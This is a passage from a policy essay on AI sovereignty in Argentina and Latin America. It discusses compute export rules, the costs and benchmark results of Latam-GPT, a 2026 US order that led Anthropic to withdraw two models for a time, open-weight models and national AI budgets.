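But turning a patent into a working power station takes a long time. Argentina began building a smaller prototype, CAREM, in 2014 and had not finished it ten years later. Stargate's first phase was due in 2027, far too soon for a new reactor. The policy has also lost Reidel, its best-known advocate in government. He went on to run Nucleoeléctrica, the state nuclear company, but left in February 2026 and now faces criminal charges, according to the Buenos Aires Times.

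The nuclear plan could nevertheless be the hub policy's best answer to the uranium comparison. If a foreign data centre agreed to buy power from an Argentine reactor for twenty years, INVAP would have a customer at home and a design to show buyers abroad. Argentina would then be selling engineering as well as energy. The contract would have to name the reactor, because a company in a hurry would otherwise choose gas.

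### Who controls rented compute

Argentina has little need to host compute as long as local firms can rent it from anywhere, which depends on the owners of the servers, and the governments with power over them, being willing to rent. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026) describes a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting chips abroad that they could not import. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expected that losing this access completely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more.

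Argentina is not a target of the rule, and Milei is on good terms with Washington. But his successors may not be, and the rule shows that a government can restrict rented compute in other countries. Yankelevich and his co-authors finished their paper long before the rule and did not consider that a foreign government might cut off firms' access to compute.

Hosting a foreign data centre would do little to remove this risk. The centre would probably run on the same American chips and depend on the United States for replacements. The November rule applies based on who uses the computing power, so Washington could write a similar one for Argentine customers of a data centre in Neuquén. Under the Stargate plan, OpenAI would buy the capacity, which might leave local firms with none.

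Argentina could protect itself better by adding a fifth condition to the four already proposed, requiring investors to reserve some capacity for local universities and firms. One per cent of a 500-megawatt centre would be 5 megawatts, enough for roughly 2,500 advanced chips. One of those chips could finish the fine-tuning job described earlier, on an 8-billion-parameter model, in less than an hour. Even a small reserve would therefore support a lot of fine-tuning, although the United States could still restrict access to it. Publicly owned machines such as Clementina, and contracts with suppliers in several countries, would give Argentine developers alternatives if that happened.

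## Whether Latin America needs its own models

Yankelevich and his co-authors acknowledge the reasons people give for building foundation models locally, such as privacy, security and better Latin American Spanish. They mention these only briefly because they think very few companies have the money and skills to compete.

Not all of these reasons require a new model. A hospital can keep its patients' records private by running a downloaded open-weight model on its own computers, and developers can train an existing model on local vocabulary. Security is harder to address because it includes the risk that a foreign company or government will cut off access.

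### DeepSeek and the cost of entry

DeepSeek released its V3 model shortly before the authors finished their paper, and put the cost of the final training run at about US$5.6 million. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, so the authors were right to be cautious about it.

The Argentine economist Cecilia Rikap gives another reason for doubt in *Teoría de la dependencia digital* (2026). Cheap models such as DeepSeek's R1, she argues, rely on distillation, in which developers train a new model on what an existing one has learned. If so, somebody still has to pay for the expensive model first. But distillation can't explain all of the saving, because V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which greatly reduces the arithmetic.

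Omar Florez, who leads pre-training (the main stage of training) for the regional model Latam-GPT, gave cost figures in the conference slides *Latam GPT* (2026). Training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens would cost US$1.2 million, while continuing to train an existing one on 300 billion tokens would cost US$360,000. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens for its Llama 3.1 model of the same size. At Florez's rates, repeating that work would take roughly US$9 million to US$18 million of compute, less than the US$35 million development bank loan that Argentina left unspent.

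A Latin American government could therefore afford to build a foundation model of some kind. But it would be paying for roughly what Meta gave away in 2024, and it would have to pay again, probably much more, to keep up. The authors' argument is strong for a company that wants to sell one of the best models, but weaker for a public project with other aims, such as training researchers.

### The case for more independence

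Rikap's title refers to dependency theory, a school of Latin American economics that became influential in the 1960s. Its proponents held that poorer countries stayed poor largely because their role in the world economy was to sell raw materials and buy manufactured goods. Rikap argues that nobody can produce AI without algorithms, data and computing infrastructure. She also points out that most machines lose value with use, whereas AI models can gain value because their owners use customers' data to improve them. People all over the world therefore do unpaid work on products that belong to a few companies.

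This is a serious objection to relying on adaptation. An Argentine firm that adapts an American company's model moves up the value chain, but if the model runs on the owner's servers, the owner can still collect fees and data. Yankelevich and his co-authors judge progress mainly by how complex and valuable the work is, but by Rikap's reasoning, ownership matters too. The objection applies much less to downloaded models, because when a firm in Rosario runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the developer gets no data from the firm's customers.

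Rikap is also more doubtful about Argentina's workforce. She does not dispute that its programmers are talented, which she credits to decades of public support for computing and software, but she says their work does not prepare them to produce frontier AI. Her point is compatible with the 2025 paper's argument, since adaptation requires people who know both AI and an industry.

Luciana Benotti, a computational linguist at the National University of Córdoba, argues for regional data, talent and infrastructure. Her work includes a collection of sentences that Latin American teachers and students wrote to test language models for stereotypes. A government that cannot build its own model can still use such data to check someone else's for stereotypes about its citizens. Her argument is closer to the 2025 paper than Rikap's is, because the paper's four conditions include data, skilled people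 and infrastructure. The main difference is that the paper contains a plan for Argentina and little about what the region could build together.

### Who built Latam-GPT, and from what

Latam-GPT is the region's best-known joint attempt to build a model. Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) launched it in February 2026. Its backers included Chile's science ministry, the regional development bank CAF and the American cloud provider Amazon Web Services. TVR reported that the project spanned 15 countries, with 65 formal partnerships and more than 100 contributors, many of them volunteers. Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, said it would give Latin America an active role in developing AI.

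Florez's slides call it the first foundation model trained in Latin America, but the team built it from an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, according to their model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They continued its pre-training on about 297 billion tokens, with regional data from 20 countries, and fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Meta's licence still applies and requires the official name to begin with "Llama".

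This makes Latam-GPT an adaptation, the second link in the paper's value chain, although 297 billion tokens is far more than an ordinary firm would use for fine-tuning. The project therefore does not disprove the authors' claim that few can afford to build base models. If anything, it shows how much a group of public institutions can do by adapting models, as the authors recommend.

It was also cheap. Particle News put funding for the first version at about US$550,000 and said the team trained it on Amazon's cloud, with more training planned on a new supercomputer at Chile's University of Tarapacá. The model now runs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. TeleSemana's *Microsoft aportará US$250.000 en créditos de Azure* (2026) reported in October that Microsoft would provide US$250,000 in cloud credits until February 2027. So the project meant to make the region less dependent uses an American base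 model and American data-centre services.

Accounts differ on which languages Latam-GPT covers. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2026) describes a training corpus that includes Indigenous languages, while Particle News said the team planned to add them. The model card lists only Spanish, Portuguese and English as supported. The corpus may well contain some Quechua or Guaraní, but a school should not count on the model to teach in either.

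### How well Latam-GPT performs

The team released the model's weights on 1 June 2026 without any test results. Vladimir Araujo, a language-model researcher, ran independent tests for *What LatamGPT Knows (and Doesn’t)* (2026), comparing Latam-GPT with Meta's instruction-following version of the same base model and with two newer, smaller models, Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. All the questions were in Spanish, and the scores are percentages of correct answers.

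| Test | Latam-GPT (70B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.6 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHOCLO: regional culture, 104,847 questions | 39.5 | 37.6 | 31.3 | 27.1 |
| Trueque: regional culture, 500 questions | 54.2 | 51.6 | 67.0 | 46.0 |
| MMLU-ProX: academic subjects | 45.8 | 61.5 | 82.9 | 77.8 |
| MGSM: school mathematics | 78.8 | 88.8 | 90.8 | 86.8 |
| HeadQA: medical exams | 51.2 | 50.4 | not valid | 52.0 |

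Araujo credits the regional data for Latam-GPT's win on CHOCLO, which covers topics such as food, wildlife and public figures. The data probably explain only a small part of its lead over Gemma. Meta's Llama already beat Gemma by 6.3 points without the regional training, which added 1.9 more. Llama's advantage may come from its size, since a larger model can memorise more rare facts. On Trueque, Latam-GPT's gain over Llama is small enough to be chance, and Gemma wins easily.

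The losses are much larger. Latam-GPT scored almost 16 points below Llama on academic subjects and 10 points below it on school mathematics. Araujo suspects *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses old abilities as further training changes its parameters. He could not confirm this because the team has not released the version from before fine-tuning. But in Florez's slides, the score on a similar academic test falls from 73% to 63% during continued pre-training, which makes forgetting the likely cause. The team tried smaller adjustments at each training step and mixed science and mathematics texts back into the training data.

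Latam-GPT is also harder to run than Gemma, so a provincial ministry would need a good reason to choose it. The model card gives 140 gigabytes of graphics memory as the minimum for the weights alone, more than twice what Gemma needs at the same precision.

Not many people seem to have tried LatamGPT. In late July, its Hugging Face page showed 891 downloads, compared with 1,980 for a small text-sorting tool by the same team. Download counts are only a rough guide because they miss people who use the model through another service. Microsoft and CENIA plan case studies in education, health and public services, which would be better evidence.

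### Local knowledge without a new model

Models do need local knowledge. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested how well models knew each country's vocabulary. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.80 for Spain, 0.74 for Mexico and 0.61 for Puerto Rico. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and leading models in late 2026 may do better. *Leveraging Wikidata for Geographically Informed Sociocultural Bias Dataset Creation* (2026) found that models answered questions about Latin American culture better in Spanish or Portuguese than in English, so Spanish itself is not the problem.

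Developers can often supply the missing facts when someone asks a question, without changing the model. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. Poulenard, Karmim and Barrière (2026), in *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering*, tried a variant that searches a graph of linked facts. It cut a model's errors on questions about Latin American culture by 72%, and ordinary document retrieval cut them slightly more. On CHOCLO, Latam-GPT made only 3% fewer errors than Llama.

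The two results are not directly comparable. Poulenard and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, and retrieval works best when the collection contains the answer, which real users cannot count on. But the gap is wide enough that retrieval looks like the better first step for most public agencies. A retrieval system is also easier to keep current, because staff can correct a document in minutes.

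In a companion essay, *Local Knowledge at a Price* (2026), Araujo asks whether the region should focus on curating data that can improve any model. Newer models will soon replace Latam-GPT, but a good collection of regional texts and test questions could be useful for years. Such a collection would fit well with the 2025 paper's emphasis on public data. Argentina could contribute agricultural records, court rulings and school materials even if it never trained a large model.

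A regional collection would not solve every problem of representation. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared three search engines with four AI assistants on about 1,900 recent events in nine countries. The assistants reproduced existing inequalities in the visibility of news sources, and in some settings worsened them. This problem comes from how the software chooses web pages, so a model that knows more about Latin America would not necessarily fix it.

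### The model withdrawal of June 2026

Security is a stronger reason for independence than culture, as a US order showed in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. The order covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Fortune (2026) reported that its less powerful Claude models stayed available.

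Users abroad then had to wait longer than some Americans. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic said these were US organisations that ran or defended critical infrastructure. Fable 5 came back for users worldwide on 1 July, according to 9to5Mac's *Claude Fable 5 cleared to return*. MLex (2026) reported that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for US organisations and that Anthropic would work with officials to extend access to international partners.

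An Argentine company that had built a product on Fable 5 would therefore have lost access to the model for 19 days. It could have limited the damage by switching to an older Claude model or another supplier. Milei's good relations with Washington would not have helped, because the order made no exception for friendly countries. Mayer Brown called a worldwide requirement of this kind unprecedented, and an American customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

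The 2025 paper predates this episode, but the episode strengthens its case for moving beyond integration. A firm that only builds software around a closed model can lose its product overnight, while one that has downloaded and adapted an open-weight model still has a working copy, as long as it can find computers to run it on.

### Chinese open-weight models

Open-weight models give Latin America much of the independence that people want from a regional model, without the cost of building one. The leading ones in late 2026 are Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. That lag will rarely matter for reading medical records or answering questions about pensions, but it matters more in cybersecurity, where attackers may have the newest models.

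Users who download a Chinese model still depend partly on its developer. The developer chose the training data and may have built in political censorship that local fine-tuning may not fully remove. It can also stop publishing new versions, and American chip restrictions could slow its work. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the White House had left open models out of its AI framework, leaving unclear how it would handle Chinese ones. If Washington discouraged their use abroad, Latin American governments might have to choose between using Chinese models and protecting their relationship with the United States.

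Using several models would reduce these risks. A public agency could keep its data and test questions separate from any one model, then switch to another when the first became outdated or unavailable. This would give the agency more technological sovereignty than committing to a single regional model. The agency would also need staff who could make the switch, so Yankelevich and his co-authors are right to emphasize skilled people so strongly.

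### National plans and their budgets

The 2025 paper compares how Argentina's neighbours plan to build these abilities.

| | Research | Computing infrastructure | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (2021) | International alliances, few specific targets | Left to its digital government strategy | Quality control and representative open data |
| Chile (2024) | Specific targets, including funds for joint projects between universities and industry | A supercomputing study and a data-centre plan | Clear rules for public–private sharing |
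| Colombia (2024) | Specific targets, including doctoral grants | No concrete action | Privacy, security and transparency standards |
| Uruguay (2024) | International alliances, few specific targets | A promise to design a plan | Open public data and shared data spaces |

All four countries want to connect AI researchers with industry and teach the public about AI. Most are vague about computing infrastructure, so in 2024 only Chile had taken concrete steps towards the equipment that regional models would need.

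For Brazil, however, the authors used a 2021 strategy, although the government had presented a much larger plan in July 2024. The 2024–2028 plan includes a powerful supercomputer and Portuguese-language models trained on Brazilian data. According to a 2025 opinion article in La Nación, *Una inteligencia artificial que hable nuestro idioma*, the plan sets aside 23 billion reais, or almost US$4 billion. Nearly 14 billion reais would support innovation in companies and more than 5 billion would go to infrastructure. The article also puts a newer Colombian plan at US$479 million over six years.

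These sums weaken the paper's finding that none of the neighbouring strategies includes a budget. They also make Argentina's position look worse, since Brazil has chosen to attempt all three links of the value chain while Argentina has no working plan for any. But governments may not spend what they budget, and Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, reported that AI strategies across the region were moving faster than their funding.

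That finding comes from the 2026 edition of the Latin American AI index, which CENIA, a Chilean centre, produces with a United Nations commission. The index gave Chile 71.4 points, Brazil 68.4, Uruguay 67, Colombia 56.8 and Argentina 55.6. Because CENIA is Chilean, the exact order should be treated with some caution, but Argentina is well behind the top three. TeleSemana's *ILIA 2026* (2026) also reported that Brazil had about nine-tenths of the region's capacity in graphics processors, the main chips for AI, and that Germany had 29 times as much as Brazil.

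### CENIA and regional cooperation

Latin America has so little compute outside Brazil that most countries have a strong reason to share. The presenters of the 2026 index urged governments to share and to rely less on large technology companies. Brookings considers the cooperation between institutions, rather than the technology, the most remarkable part of Latam-GPT.

Yankelevich and his co-authors recommend that Argentina develop advanced skills through its own centres and with allies. They give the example of Chile, which created CENIA and hosts a laboratory of Inria, France's national computing research institute. They want an Argentine centre that would hire leading specialists and connect researchers at home and abroad. They do not design a regional institution or discuss who would pay for one. Yankelevich's network of Latin American specialists abroad is more regional, but it shares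 people and knowledge rather than computers.

Barrios (2026), in *Centro Nacional de IA busca generar “conocimiento profundo”*, reported that Uruguay's national AI centre also plans specialised language models for the country and aims to connect universities, the state and industry. CAMIA was supposed to do something similar in Argentina. Several small national models could duplicate one another's work, although Rodrigo Durán, CENIA's chief executive, has said in La Nación that he does not want to compete with other initiatives.

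Countries could sensibly share what is expensive or useful to everyone, such as computing time, texts and tests, and adapt models separately for their own hospitals, farms and courts. Argentina's AI policies have rarely survived a change of president, but a project with several member governments could carry on if one of them lost interest. That might be a reason for Argentina to join, though the authors do not give it. Argentina could still stop paying its share, but its researchers would have a project to rejoin later.
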